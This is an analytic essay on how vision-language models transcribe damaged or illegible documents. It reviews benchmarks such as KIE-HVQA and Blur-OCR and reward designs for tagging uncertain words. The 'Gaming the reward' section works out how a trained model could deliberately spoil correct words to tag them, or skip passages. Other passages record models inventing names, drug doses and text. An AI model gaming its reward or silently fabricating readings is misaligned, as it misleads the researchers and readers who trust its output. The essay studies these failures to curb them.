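Other researchers have told models not to guess but have not given them a marker to use instead. Greif, Griesshaber and Greif (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition*, tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on thirty pages from German-language city directories printed between 1754 and 1870. Some of the scans include a strip of the neighbouring page, and an early version of the prompt did not stop the model from transcribing it. The researchers asked Gemini to revise the prompt until this stopped happening, and the final prompt contained no human-written text.

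Much of the final prompt is in capital letters, and it includes a warning that humanity depends on the model's precision. The prompt forbids guessing, and one rule reads "PARTIAL WORDS, BLURRED TEXT, OR INCOMPLETE CHARACTERS DO NOT EXIST." It also forbids comments, which seems to rule out marking unreadable text.

The rule is the same for a word under a stain and a word at the edge of the scan. Deleting words at the edge is right, because half a surname from the neighbouring page could add a resident who doesn't exist. But a model that followed the rule would also silently omit the stained name in the account book.

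A second prompt, for turning the directories into a table, goes further and instructs the model to delete any entry that is cropped or unclear. It allows the value "null" for a missing field, but "null" also describes a resident who never had an occupation listed. A historian counting a town's tailors from the table could get too low a number, with the largest shortfall in the most worn volumes. Differences in paper quality could then look like changes between decades.

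The rule probably did little harm on these thirty pages. Greif and colleagues' best method, in which a model corrects a first transcription against the image, had a CER below 1%, and CER counts every missing letter. But the pages are printed and mostly readable, and the same prompt could remove much more text from a damaged collection.

In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a prompt with no rule for illegible text, so the models had neither a marker to use nor permission to leave a gap. They collected 99,491 historical pages in 46 language groups and tested many VLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a sample. They instructed the models to transcribe all visible text without modernising the spelling and to skip anything that isn't text.

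The researchers examined 50 outputs from a small model, Qwen 2.5 VL 3B, and found major hallucinations in 36% of them. For an 18th-century Dutch letter, the model produced text such as "This is a letter" in Dutch. It picked up a few words, including "India" and "queen", from an 1857 Birmingham newspaper and wrote a report that the Queen was leaving for Calcutta.

People had already transcribed these pages, so the text was legible even though the model couldn't read it. A reader of the transcription needs a marker whether a passage is illegible to everyone or only to the model, but an instruction about "unreadable text" doesn't make clear which is meant. To use a marker properly here, the model would have to judge its own ability as well as the condition of the paper.

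Semnani and colleagues then trained the same small model on their collection to produce CHURRO, and found no major hallucinations in its 50 outputs. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, and CHURRO did get stuck repeating a phrase on a Latin manuscript. Even so, the fall from 18 cases to none is large, and it came without any instruction about illegible text. Learning to read the material leaves a model with fewer words to guess, but doesn't teach it to mark the ones it still can't read.

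### Six marks per page

*A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a much larger trial of marks. The papers of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian pioneer of rocket theory, fill 51,008 scans, most of them handwritten. The instruction required the model to mark uncertain readings with "[?]" and passages it could not read with the Russian word for "illegible" in brackets. The Berrutti prompt did not distinguish between the two.

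The models' transcriptions contain 299,939 marks for unreadable text, about six per scan. The marks are more common where reading is harder, with 3.9 per hundred words on handwriting and 0.5 on typescript. Beskorovainyi used this difference to check a program that sorted the scans into handwriting and typescript by measuring the ink. In the disagreements he describes, the program had mislabeled the page, and the frequency of marks matched its actual type, so a page with many marks is probably hard to read.

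Nobody has checked the transcriptions against the scans, so it is unknown whether any particular mark is on the right word. The accuracy figures suggest that most errors are unmarked. For one handwritten article that also exists in print, the transcription had 73.7% of the words right after an adjustment for old spelling, or about 26 errors per hundred words. With 3.9 marks per hundred words, at most 15% of those errors could be marked, even if every mark were on a wrong word. In another sample, 55 pages from two files, the median word accuracy was 34%, and the same calculation gives at most 6%.

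These estimates are rough because the rate of 3.9 is an average for a larger set of pages, one marker can stand for a whole passage, and the printed editions don't always match the manuscripts. But errors outnumber marks by too much for a reader to trust an unmarked word. The transcription shows only the uncertainty that the models marked, although Beskorovainyi describes it as having "its uncertainty visible".

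The model also got stuck on 236 scans and repeated a line of markup, in one case 635 times, which added 6,189 false marks to an early published total. Someone noticed the error when opening a file; no statistical check had revealed it.

### Commercial models and doubtful handwriting

Beskorovainyi doesn't name the models, so the results can't be attributed to Gemini, GPT or Claude. The Blur-OCR project scored named commercial models on their uncertainty tags, and a study of signals inside vision-language models tested a prompt that allowed the answer "I don't know".

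*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the commercial models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 500 documents in difficult handwriting, mostly in Chinese and English. It used a standard transcription prompt, so it did not test how models mark unreadable text. People also transcribed the documents, in a single pass and without help.

One document is a Chinese medical record with three diagnoses: acute inflammation of the lymph nodes near the bowel, acute enteritis, and inflammation of the last part of the small intestine. The human transcriber couldn't read the first two and typed question marks, roughly one per character. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote diverticulitis and colon polyps for those two and got only the third right. Where the doctor wrote that the patient should continue taking oral medicine, the human transcriber typed question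 marks followed by "oral medicine". Gemini named two drugs and gave a dose of 50 mg three times a day for one of them.

Another document is a handwritten copy of a famous poem by Su Shi. The human transcriber put question marks in place of a few characters that many Chinese readers could have supplied from memory. Gemini filled in the line, added a character that the copyist had left out, and restored the textbook order of two characters that the copyist had swapped.

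Caution did not earn the human transcribers a better score. On ordinary text, their edit distance was 30.08%, against 24.32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (lower is better). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's closer match to the expected format, but the question marks must also have raised the human edit distance.

The researchers also measured how many errors came from the language prior. They counted an error as prior-driven if the wrong text was more predictable than the right text, according to a separate language model. By this measure, 63% to 91% of the models' errors were prior-driven, compared with 49% of the people's.

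That gap comes mainly from tables and formulas. On ordinary text, the figures were 67% for people, 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73% for Claude Opus 4.8, and eight of the 18 models had lower figures than people. So when people got ordinary text wrong, they leaned towards the predictable word about as often as the models did, as Youtie's account of reading would suggest. In the medical record, the person had a different advantage because they also marked what was unreadable.

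The benchmark can't show what a model does with text that nobody can read. If annotators could not identify a character with help from experts or the writer's transcript, they masked it in the image and left it out of the scoring. Somebody could therefore read every character those question marks stood for, though not in a single reading without help.

### Lost names or false names

A transcription with fewer errors is not always safer to use. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) describes a specialised model for court rolls and a second version in which Gemini corrects the model's output. On a difficult case of 161 words, Gemini's corrections reduced the errors from 24 to 10. The medievalists on the team still warn that the corrected version might mislead researchers where the uncorrected one would not.

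Models can also invent text when they transcribe print. In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), a project on German patents, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the human research assistants on 27 of 41 files, but it invented part of one patent's title and completed another entry with four words that were not in the image.

A team at the University of South Carolina decided this risk was too high. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, describe a chatbot that answers questions about the state's civil rights history. Its main source is the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper publisher and political organiser. The library had transcribed them in 2018 with ABBYY FineReader, an older OCR program, and the results were often poor. Handwriting came out garbled, and the transcript of one printed document contained only two words.

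The team tried newer multimodal models on handwritten historical documents. The transcriptions were fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable for the names of people, organisations and places. The team kept the 2018 text because "a loss of information is preferable to the fabrication of information". This puts c, the scoring rule's penalty for a wrong reading, above zero, but the team doesn't say by how much. It also gives no figures from the pilot tests, so readers can't compare how many names the old program lost with how many the new models would have got wrong.

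The team removed transcripts with too little recognisable language and cleaned the rest, reducing the text by about 16%. The remaining text still contains guesses, because the team corrected it with a spelling tool based partly on Wikipedia articles about Southern and civil rights history. Such a tool could change the garbled name of an unknown activist into the name of a famous one.

Aydin and colleagues chose to discard some transcripts rather than risk false names, though either error would be unmarked. Someone who asks the chatbot about a person named only in a discarded transcript may never learn that the letter exists. The choice is still reasonable for names, because the library can transcribe the letter again with a better system, whereas a plausible false name makes it hard to notice that the letter needs transcribing again.

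## KIE-HVQA: tagging hidden characters on cards and receipts

An instruction to mark unreadable text works only if the model can recognise such text, and most models get little training in this. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeing is Believing?* that developers have few annotated images of damaged documents and usually assume a clean page in the examples they use to teach models to follow instructions. The researchers, at the technology company ByteDance, built the KIE-HVQA benchmark to measure the resulting guesses and trained a small VLM to mark hidden characters one at a time.

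KIE stands for key information extraction, the task of finding a particular fact in a document, such as a total or a date. A model answers a question about an image instead of transcribing the whole page. One question is about the price of a drink on a bill, where the digit before ".00" is hidden. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL answered "$5.00". Another is about a five-letter name on a card, where only the first three letters, "Emi", are visible. Qwen2.5-VL answered "Emily", although "Emile" fits just as well.

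The researchers took legible images, located the characters that answer each question, and blurred or covered some of them. They therefore know the original text and exactly where the damage is, which nobody knows for the worst pages of the Berrutti Archive. The benchmark has 400 test items and 2,000 training examples. A hundred of the test items come from OCRBench, a test of how well models read text. The rest use either receipts from the WildReceipt collection or cards and documents with fictional details. These cards and documents were made from 200 templates that GPT-4o generated.

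### Three classes of character

KIE-HVQA classifies each character by how well a person could read it: clear, partly hidden but still recognisable, or unrecognisable. In He et al.'s example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered e and a completely covered t and i, and is written as `B<part_occluded>[e]au<occluded>[ti]ful`.

The "ti" in brackets can only be a record of what the researchers covered, since a model that wrote it would be guessing. In the benchmark's sample answers, a hidden character has a bare tag with no letter after it. The card with the name, for instance, has the reference answer `<part_occluded>[E]mi<occluded><occluded>`. On that pattern, the model should treat "Beautiful" like this:

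| Letters | Class | Tagged reading | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, a, u, f, u, l | clear | the letter itself | the letter itself |
| e | partly hidden | `<part_occluded>[e]` | e |
| t, i | unrecognisable | `<occluded>` for each | a space |

The final text is "Beau", a gap and "ful". Any English reader could fill the gap, and an editor following the Leiden conventions would print "Beau[ti]ful", but KIE-HVQA has no sign for a restoration. Its rule applies to each letter separately, however obvious the word is. This is too strict for ordinary prose but about right for a price or an identity number, where the neighbouring characters give almost no clue to the missing one.

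In the account book, the stained first name would become an M, three tags for hidden letters and an a. A descendant would learn as much from this as from the Leiden "M...a". The tags would work less well for the worn o in "Holm", because the tag for a partly hidden letter holds only one reading. It would show that the o is damaged but not that it might be an e. A smudged letter that could only be an o would get the same tag, though it would get no dot under the strict Leiden rule.

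### Who decides what a person can read

According to the proceedings version of the paper, He and colleagues decided which damaged characters a person could read by cutting each one out of its image and showing it to two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each model judged whether the character was visible, and a human expert settled disagreements. The preprint mentions the models but not the expert.

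Cutting the character out is a good idea, because it removes the context that Youtie's editors could not forget. But when the two models agreed on a label, no person had to check it. Both models could recognise a shape that most people would find unreadable, or fail on one that people can read easily. He et al. report no test of how well the labels match human readers, or of how well human readers match each other. The two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, are also among the systems tested, so they were scored against labels they helped produce.

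Because the tags are based on what a person can read, a reader can use them to decide whether to check the scan. If the labels are right, checking won't help with a character tagged as hidden, but it might with one tagged as partly hidden. Guan and colleagues instead define uncertainty by whether the model's own reading is likely to be wrong.

The human standard is awkward for the model, though. The model has to guess when it can't read a character that a person could, and leave a gap when it can read one that a person couldn't.

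A model sometimes misreads a legible character because it uses the image poorly. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which includes KIE-HVQA among its tests, found that models often attend to the right part of an image even when they answer wrongly. Enlarging that part raised the score of an earlier model, Qwen-VL, from 77.3 to 84.1 on DocVQA, a document question-answering test. For some misread characters, enlarging the relevant part of the image may therefore be better than marking them illegible.

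### Training with worked examples and rewards

He et al. started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate worked examples in which reasoning about the damage precedes the tagged answer. The images for this stage showed words in random fonts with varying amounts of damage.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning used to train the model. GPT-4o received the image, the question and the correct answer, and produced a description of the image and a draft of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that cannot process images, then turned this material into the final version. Such explanations can teach the format of a good answer very well, but they may be less reliable for teaching a model to tell a blurred 3 from a blurred 8, because GPT-4o did not have to work out the answer from the image and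 DeepSeek-R1 worked only from text.

The second stage used GRPO with a reward made of three similarity scores. Each score compares part of the output with the reference:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

The reward is a weighted sum of three scores, one for the clear characters, one for the unclear ones and one for the final text. The preprint doesn't give the weights. A second formula also includes counts of elements in the output, apparently as a penalty when they are wrong.

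The word "beautiful" shows what this reward encourages. The table assumes equal weights and no penalty for counts. It also assumes that the software treats untagged letters as clear, that only the e is classed as unclear, and that the final text has one space for each hidden letter.

| Output | Clear | Unclear | Final text | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e tagged as partly hidden, t and i as hidden | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
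| t and i tagged as hidden, e left untagged | 0.86 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| "Beautiful" with no tags | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| All nine letters tagged as hidden | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An unmarked guess now scores about half as much as the correct answer, and marking everything scores almost nothing. Guessing the right letters doesn't raise the score, because the reference has spaces in the gap. "Beautiful" gets the same score as the word with two wrong letters there. Under ordinary CER, "Beautiful" would get a perfect score.

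### Results

The preprint reports these scores, averaged over the three groups of test items:

| System | Clear | Unclear | Final text | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained 7B model, both stages | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |
| Trained 7B model, worked examples only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
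| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.64 | 32.81 | 16.95 | 22.14 |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.09 | 8.59 | 6.43 | 7.04 |

The trained model came first, 23 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 28 ahead of GPT-4o. The comparison models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table doesn't show how the commercial models of late 2026 would do.

He and colleagues report different leads over GPT-4o in different versions of the paper. The proceedings text gives about 28 points, which is the figure to use because it matches the scores. The abstract on the preprint's listing page gives 22 points, which was the lead after the first stage of training (52.20 − 30.21) and may be left over from an earlier draft.

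Most of the lead came from the worked examples, with GRPO adding about six points. To find out which parts of the reward mattered, He and colleagues repeated the training with only one of the three similarity scores at a time:

| Similarity scores in the reward | Clear | Unclear | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear characters only | 50.64 | 44.15 | 53.34 |
| Final text only | 51.06 | 54.06 | 54.24 |
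| All three | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 |

They conclude that the combination works best. The model trained only on worked examples had already scored 57.25 on unclear characters. Assuming these runs started from that model, as the full version did, rewarding only clear characters raised the final text score by almost four points but cut the unclear-character score by 13. This is direct evidence for the worry that training on accuracy alone can weaken a model's habit of marking doubt. The paper doesn't include a run that rewarded only unclear characters, which would have shown whether the opposite happens too.

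Learning to mark hidden characters did not noticeably harm the model's ordinary reading. On three parts of OCRBench, the trained model scored 180 for text in everyday scenes, 179 for documents and 183 for key information. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 181, 181 and 182. Heavy tagging of clean text should have lowered the trained model's scores, unless the OCRBench prompt didn't ask for tags.

### Reading the scores

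He and colleagues describe the lead over GPT-4o, an average of 58.05 against 30.21, as a gain in "hallucination-free accuracy". But these scores measure text similarity, not the percentage of answers free of invented text.

Two of the paper's examples, both from food labels, show why. GPT-4o read a sodium value as "224mg". The middle digit was partly hidden, so the reference is `2<part_occluded>[2]4mg`, and GPT-4o's only mistake was omitting the tag. An untrained Qwen model read a carbohydrate value as "54.1g" when the second digit was completely hidden, so it made up the 4. A pharmacist would care far more about the invented digit than about the missing tag. But if untagged characters count as clear, each answer has one extra character among five, and both get 0.8 on the clear score. The final-text score does separate them, with 1.0 for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Qwen, but GPT-4o gets zero for unclear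 characters even though it read the unclear digit correctly.

Many of the low scores probably reflect tagging errors more than misreading. InternVL3-78B scored 1.90 on the clear characters in the OCRBench items, lower than the much smaller InternVL3-8B. A large VLM is unlikely to have misread nearly every legible character. GPT-4o also did worse on clear characters than on unclear ones, which would be odd if the scores measured only reading ability. A model that used the wrong tags or added a sentence of explanation could lose most of its points however well it read the image. The preprint doesn't give the prompt for the comparison models, so readers can't judge how clearly it explained the format. The trained model had thousands of training examples in that format and a separate reward for following it.

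Gemini 2.5 Pro provides a better comparison, at least on the OCRBench items, where it scored 55.34 on clear characters and 56.18 on the final text, against 57.52 and 57.59 for the trained model. The two must have read the images and used the format about equally well. On unclear characters, however, the trained model scored 74.03 to Gemini's 53.85. This 20-point gap is probably the best evidence that the training taught the model something about damage as well as how to use the tags.

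The overall averages make the trained model's lead over Gemini look larger. On receipts, the trained model scored 58.09 and Gemini 26.89, and receipts must make up about 60% of the total to produce the published averages. A simple mean of the three groups would give Gemini about 41 instead of 35. The second stage of training used part of WildReceipt, so the model had practiced on the same kind of receipt.

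Some of the numbers in the preprint also look like copying errors. Qwen2.5-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B have the same score in all 16 columns, to two decimal places. At least one row must be wrong, and the small model is listed as 7B elsewhere in the paper. If the small model's row is wrong, there is no valid score for the model before training, so there is no way to tell how much training improved it. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-78B have identical scores on cards. Gemini's score for the final text on cards, 26.77, is the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and about 20 points below Gemini's other two card scores. These problems don't affect the trained model's own scores, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between the other models.

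### From a test item to an archive

KIE-HVQA does not test the trained model on documents damaged by age or use. Software that blurs or covers a few characters leaves the rest of the image sharp, and the model may have learned to spot the edges of that damage. The damage on the Berrutti microfilm has no such clear edges.

Damage is also much more common in the benchmark than in most archives, because the researchers damaged the characters that the questions ask about. Suppose a model marks 90% of hidden characters and wrongly marks 1% of clear ones. These rates are invented, since the paper reports neither. In a test where a third of the characters are hidden, about 98% of the marks would be right. In an archive where one character in a thousand is hidden, only about 8% would be right, and readers would soon stop checking them. Unmarked text would be much more reliable in the archive than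 in the test, with about one unmarked hidden character in every 10,000. At 2,000 characters a page, that is still one every five pages, and it could be a digit in a date.

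## Blur-OCR: training a model to bracket its doubtful words

The tags in KIE-HVQA depend on what a person could read. In their work on damaged pages, Guan and colleagues instead used the standard that a model should tag the words it has probably got wrong. The model transcribes everything, including its guesses, and encloses the doubtful parts in uncertainty tags. It should tag a sharp word that it misreads, but not a blurred word that it works out correctly.

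A model that guesses "Maria" for the stained name in the account book should put the guess in `<C>` tags and write "Paid to `<C>Maria</C>` Holm for two days' washing". A model that guesses "Marta" should write the name without tags, even though the stain is just as dark.

This standard doesn't require anyone to judge legibility, which Youtie found experts disagree about. A program can find every error by comparing the transcription with the correct text, but for a badly damaged page, getting the correct text often requires a second copy. Guan and colleagues avoided this problem by damaging pages themselves. Their benchmark, Blur-OCR, uses text from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. They added noise, blur, background textures and patches that hide some of the text, and lowered the resolution. This gave them 107,520 images for training and 2,048 for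 testing.

### Precision and recall

A tagging model can leave an error untagged, or it can tag a word that is right. Precision and recall measure these two failures separately:

precision = tagged errors / (tagged errors + correct words tagged)

recall = tagged errors / (tagged errors + untagged errors)

Precision is the share of tagged words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that have a tag. The F1 score combines them:

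F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high score by doing well on only one. If a page has 20 errors in 100 words and the model tags every word, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2. Their plain average is 0.6, but F1 is 0.33.

Omitted words need a special rule, since a tag can't enclose a word that isn't there. The scoring software lines up the transcription with the correct text and treats missing words as tagged if they fall next to a tag's edge. If the model leaves out the first name and writes "Paid `<C>to</C>` Holm", the omission counts as a tagged error and "to" counts as a correct word with a needless tag. The model gets credit for a warning in roughly the right place, but a reader who sees a doubtful "to" is unlikely to suspect that a name is missing after it.

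### Tags on the model's own mistakes

Like He and colleagues, Guan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. The first, which they call a cold start, is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples. To make the examples, the researchers had the model, before fine-tuning, transcribe damaged images and compared its output with the correct text. Wherever the two differed, they put tags around the model's version. If the model had left something out, they tagged the nearest word. The cold start used about 48,000 pairs of images and transcriptions.

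So the example for the stained line contains the model's own misreading, `<C>Maria</C>`, even though the correct name is known to be "Marta". The model can't see "Marta" under the stain, so an example with `<C>Marta</C>` would teach it to tag a word that it wouldn't write there. With its own reading in the example, the model can learn which circumstances lead it to make mistakes. But it also practises the mistakes, which could make it less accurate, so the researchers mixed in clean pairs of images and correct text.

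Guan and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone is poorly suited to teaching a model to tag doubtful words, because it scores a transcription one token at a time. Suppose the ideal tag covers five words. A tag that opens one word early is still nearly as useful to the reader, but if the model leaves out the closing mark, the tag is broken and the scoring software discards it. Token-by-token scoring can penalize both errors equally. The value of a tag depends on where it starts and ends and on what else the model has tagged, so the researchers wanted a score for the whole transcription.

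Reinforcement learning alone can only favour some of the outputs that a model already produces over others, and the untrained model almost never writes a `<C>`. Without the cold start, tag F1 was 0.009. In a run whose cold-start examples had tags in random places, F1 reached 0.298, but the model had learned little beyond the format. Its word accuracy was 0.752, and at that accuracy a model that tagged every word would have an F1 of about 0.40. Both runs used a reward that counted characters, whereas the final version counted words, so the difference between 0.009 and the final model's 0.685 can't be attributed entirely to the cold start.

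It mattered a good deal whether training worked at the level of characters or words. A word-level example tags the whole word, as in `<C>Maria</C>`, while a character-level one tags only the doubtful letter, as in `Mar<C>i</C>a`, much like a Leiden dot under the i. The best results came from character-level examples followed by a word-level reward. The character-level examples taught the model to draw tight boundaries, and the word-level reward was easier to obtain, so the model improved more steadily. With word-level examples and a character-level reward, F1 was only 0.300, hardly better than with random tags, though this model read much more accurately, getting 83.0% of the words right.

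### One reward for reading and tagging

The second stage is GRPO, which needs a score for each transcription. A machine-written summary of the paper by Guan and colleagues gives the reward as

R = max{0, (1 − e) + ληeF}

The symbols have these meanings:

- e is the error rate, in characters or in words. If the software counts words, 20 errors in 100 words make e = 0.2, and 1 − e is the word accuracy.
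- F is a version of F1 with an adjustable balance: F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall). With β = 1 it is ordinary F1. The researchers set β to 0.5, which gives precision more weight.
- λ (lambda) limits how much of the loss from errors the model can win back by tagging them. The researchers set it to 0.9.
- η (eta) is normally 1. It drops to ½ if the lengths of the transcription and the correct text differ by a factor of more than 1.3.
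- max{0, …} stops the reward from going below zero. This matters only if e is above 1, as in a repetition loop.

Errors lower the reward by e, and good tags restore up to 90% of that loss. The reward for a page with 20 errors in 100 words is 0.80 without tags and 0.98 with tags on every error and nowhere else.

GRPO turns these rewards into training. Yu (2025), in *DocThinker*, a paper on document understanding, traces the method to an earlier project called DeepSeekMath. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second model, the critic, to estimate how good an output is. GRPO does without the critic and compares outputs with each other:

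1. The model transcribes the same image several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the results differ.
2. The formula gives each transcription a reward.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the transcription's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens in transcriptions with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in the others less likely.

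Here are four possible outputs for the eight words of the stained line:

| Output | e | F | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Maria", no tag | 0.125 | 0 | 0.875 | −1.5 |
| "Maria" tagged | 0.125 | 1 | 0.988 | +0.8 |
| "Maria Holm" tagged | 0.125 | 0.56 | 0.938 | −0.3 |
| "Marta", no tag | 0 | – | 1 | +1.0 |

The silent guess scores lowest, although CER would favour it over a tagged one. "Marta" scores highest, but the image contains no evidence for choosing it. Over many pages, rewarding correct guesses strengthens the model's preference for whichever guess is usually right, so this training can reinforce the language prior while teaching the model to tag.

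Two brakes keep each update small. For each output, training maximises

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − κD

where A is the advantage and r is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The clip function limits r to a narrow band around 1, so the model gains nothing by moving further in one step. D measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and κ sets the price of drifting.

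### Gaming the reward

A model trained with reinforcement learning can raise its score in ways its designers didn't intend. Guan and colleagues dealt with three of them: making errors in order to tag them, shortening the output, and tagging too much. The table shows the score the formula gives for each of these and for honest tagging, on a 100-word page where the model would normally get 20 words wrong.

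| What the model does | Errors | Tagged errors | Correct words tagged | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tags nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Tags every word | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.84 |
| Spoils ten correct words and tags them | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Tags ten of its ordinary errors | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Tags all its ordinary errors | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Leaves out 40 words, including the 20 it would get wrong, next to one tagged word | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0.78 |

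Deliberate errors are the easiest to tag, so λ is kept below 1 to discourage them. Because neither η nor F can exceed 1, the reward is at most 1 − (1 − λ)e, and this maximum falls with every extra error. With λ at 0.9, it is 0.98 for 20 errors and 0.97 for 30. Guan and colleagues take this to mean that an extra error always lowers the reward, even if the model tags it perfectly.

That is true of a model that already tags all its errors and nothing else. Other models are below the ceiling and can raise their reward by spoiling words. In the table, a model that tags nothing can go from 0.80 to 0.89 this way. Tagging ten ordinary errors would bring it to 0.95, but the model has to find them first. If only five of its ten tags fall on real errors, the reward is 0.875, which is less than it would get from spoiling ten words. Honest tagging earns a higher reward than spoiling once about two thirds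 of the tags are right.

The incentive to spoil words shrinks as tagging improves. With these settings and no needless tags, spoiling and tagging one more word raises the reward only while more than half of the errors are untagged. The final model tags about 62% of its errors, and by the same calculation, with its needless tags included, spoiling a word would slightly lower its reward. So the bound doesn't rule out manufactured errors, but a model that learns to tag its genuine errors can reach a point where manufacturing more wouldn't raise its reward.

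The experiments fit this. When the researchers set λ to 1, so that perfect tags cancelled the whole penalty for an error, tag F1 rose to 0.811 but word accuracy fell to 0.767, because the model was making errors it could tag. With λ at 0.9, tag F1 was lower but word accuracy was 0.839, so anyone who compared the two models by tag F1 alone would have chosen the less accurate one.

Under the rule for omitted words, a model can raise its score by skipping a whole passage next to a tag, because it gets credit for catching every missing word. Without η, the last row of the table would score 0.95, as much as tagging ten ordinary errors. With η halving the refund, it scores 0.78, less than tagging nothing. In a run without η, the model did learn to shorten its output, with a tag F1 of 0.577 and a word accuracy of 0.782.

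However, η has no effect until the lengths differ by a factor of 1.3, so a model can drop up to 23 words in 100 without losing any of the refund. If the 20 errors are all in one blurred passage, a model that skips the passage and tags a single word next to it scores 0.97. A model that writes out 20 guesses and tags them scores 0.98. The scores are nearly the same, even though the tagged guesses give a reader possible readings to check, while the skipped passage leaves no marker to show that text is missing.

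### How much doubt earns a tag

A low β discourages the model from tagging too many words. On a page with many errors, tagging one more word raises F if that word's chance of being wrong is greater than F/(1 + β²). The final model's F is about 0.73, so with β at 0.5 the threshold is 0.58. A model that maximised this reward would leave "Maria" untagged at a probability of 0.7, because the name's 0.3 chance of being wrong is below the threshold. With β at 1.2, the threshold would be about 0.3. Guan and colleagues tried that value, and precision collapsed. Tag F1 was 0.558, and word accuracy fell to 0.814.

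So β determines how much doubt a word needs before it gets a tag, much as the penalty c determines when a model should write a marker. A threshold of 0.58 is reasonable for someone searching an archive, who doesn't want half the page in brackets, but useless for the pharmacist, who needs a warning about a dose with even a 1% chance of being wrong.

Zeng (2026), in *UCPO*, describes a related difficulty with GRPO, where fixed rewards for uncertain answers can make a model too cautious or too confident. A tag in Blur-OCR has no fixed value, since the threshold rises with F and so with the quality of the other tags. But when a transcription has no errors, e is zero and the tagging term disappears, so a model that tags every word still earns the full reward of 1. Only habits from the cold start and the penalty for drifting from the reference model discourage such needless tagging.

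Another option is to train the model to state a confidence score alongside each answer. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, 2026) does this by rewarding a language model for calibration. In those experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, and the new reward improved it. MIT EECS's article about the work, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, suggests uses in medicine and finance, where people act on the answers. If a transcribing model gave a well-calibrated confidence score for every word, the archive and the pharmacist could each choose a threshold, instead of both having to use the one that the researchers built into Blur-OCR's tags through β.

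### What the tags catch

Guan and colleagues report in their abstract that the final model had a tag F1 of 0.685. The other scores below come from the machine-written summary, so they may include copying errors. The entropy method flags words where the model spread its probability over many possible tokens. The ensemble combines five models.

| System | Tag F1 | Word accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
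| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with entropy | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, trained to tag | 0.622 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained to tag | 0.638 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The three commercial models rarely used tags. Assuming their tags were at least as accurate as random ones, an F1 of 0.039 means that GPT-4o tagged about 2% of the words it got wrong. The same calculation gives 9% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11% to 17% for Claude Opus 4. All three would have scored higher by tagging every word. GPT-4o's F1 would then have been about 0.42, slightly above the entropy method's, partly because GPT-4o made more errors. The more words a model gets wrong, the more likely a tag is to fall on an error, so F1 scores are hard to compare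 between models that differ in accuracy.

As in the KIE-HVQA comparison, these models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to follow an unfamiliar tagging scheme. Their low scores are good evidence that the commercial models of that time didn't flag their errors with this scheme, but weaker evidence that the models had no internal sign of those errors.

Entropy is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the model's ability to follow a format. The entropy baseline also has almost the same word accuracy as the final model, 0.840 against 0.839, so accuracy can't explain the gap between 0.410 and 0.685. The ensemble narrows the gap, but it runs five models on each page. The similar accuracy of the entropy baseline and the final model also suggests that the tags barely reduce the final model's reading ability. The training worked on three different models, including one from another family,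 so it doesn't depend on a quirk of one model.

For a reader, an F1 of 0.685 is easier to judge as a page. The final model's recall was 0.620, which together with the F1 implies a precision of about 0.77. On a page of 500 words, the model would make about 80 errors:

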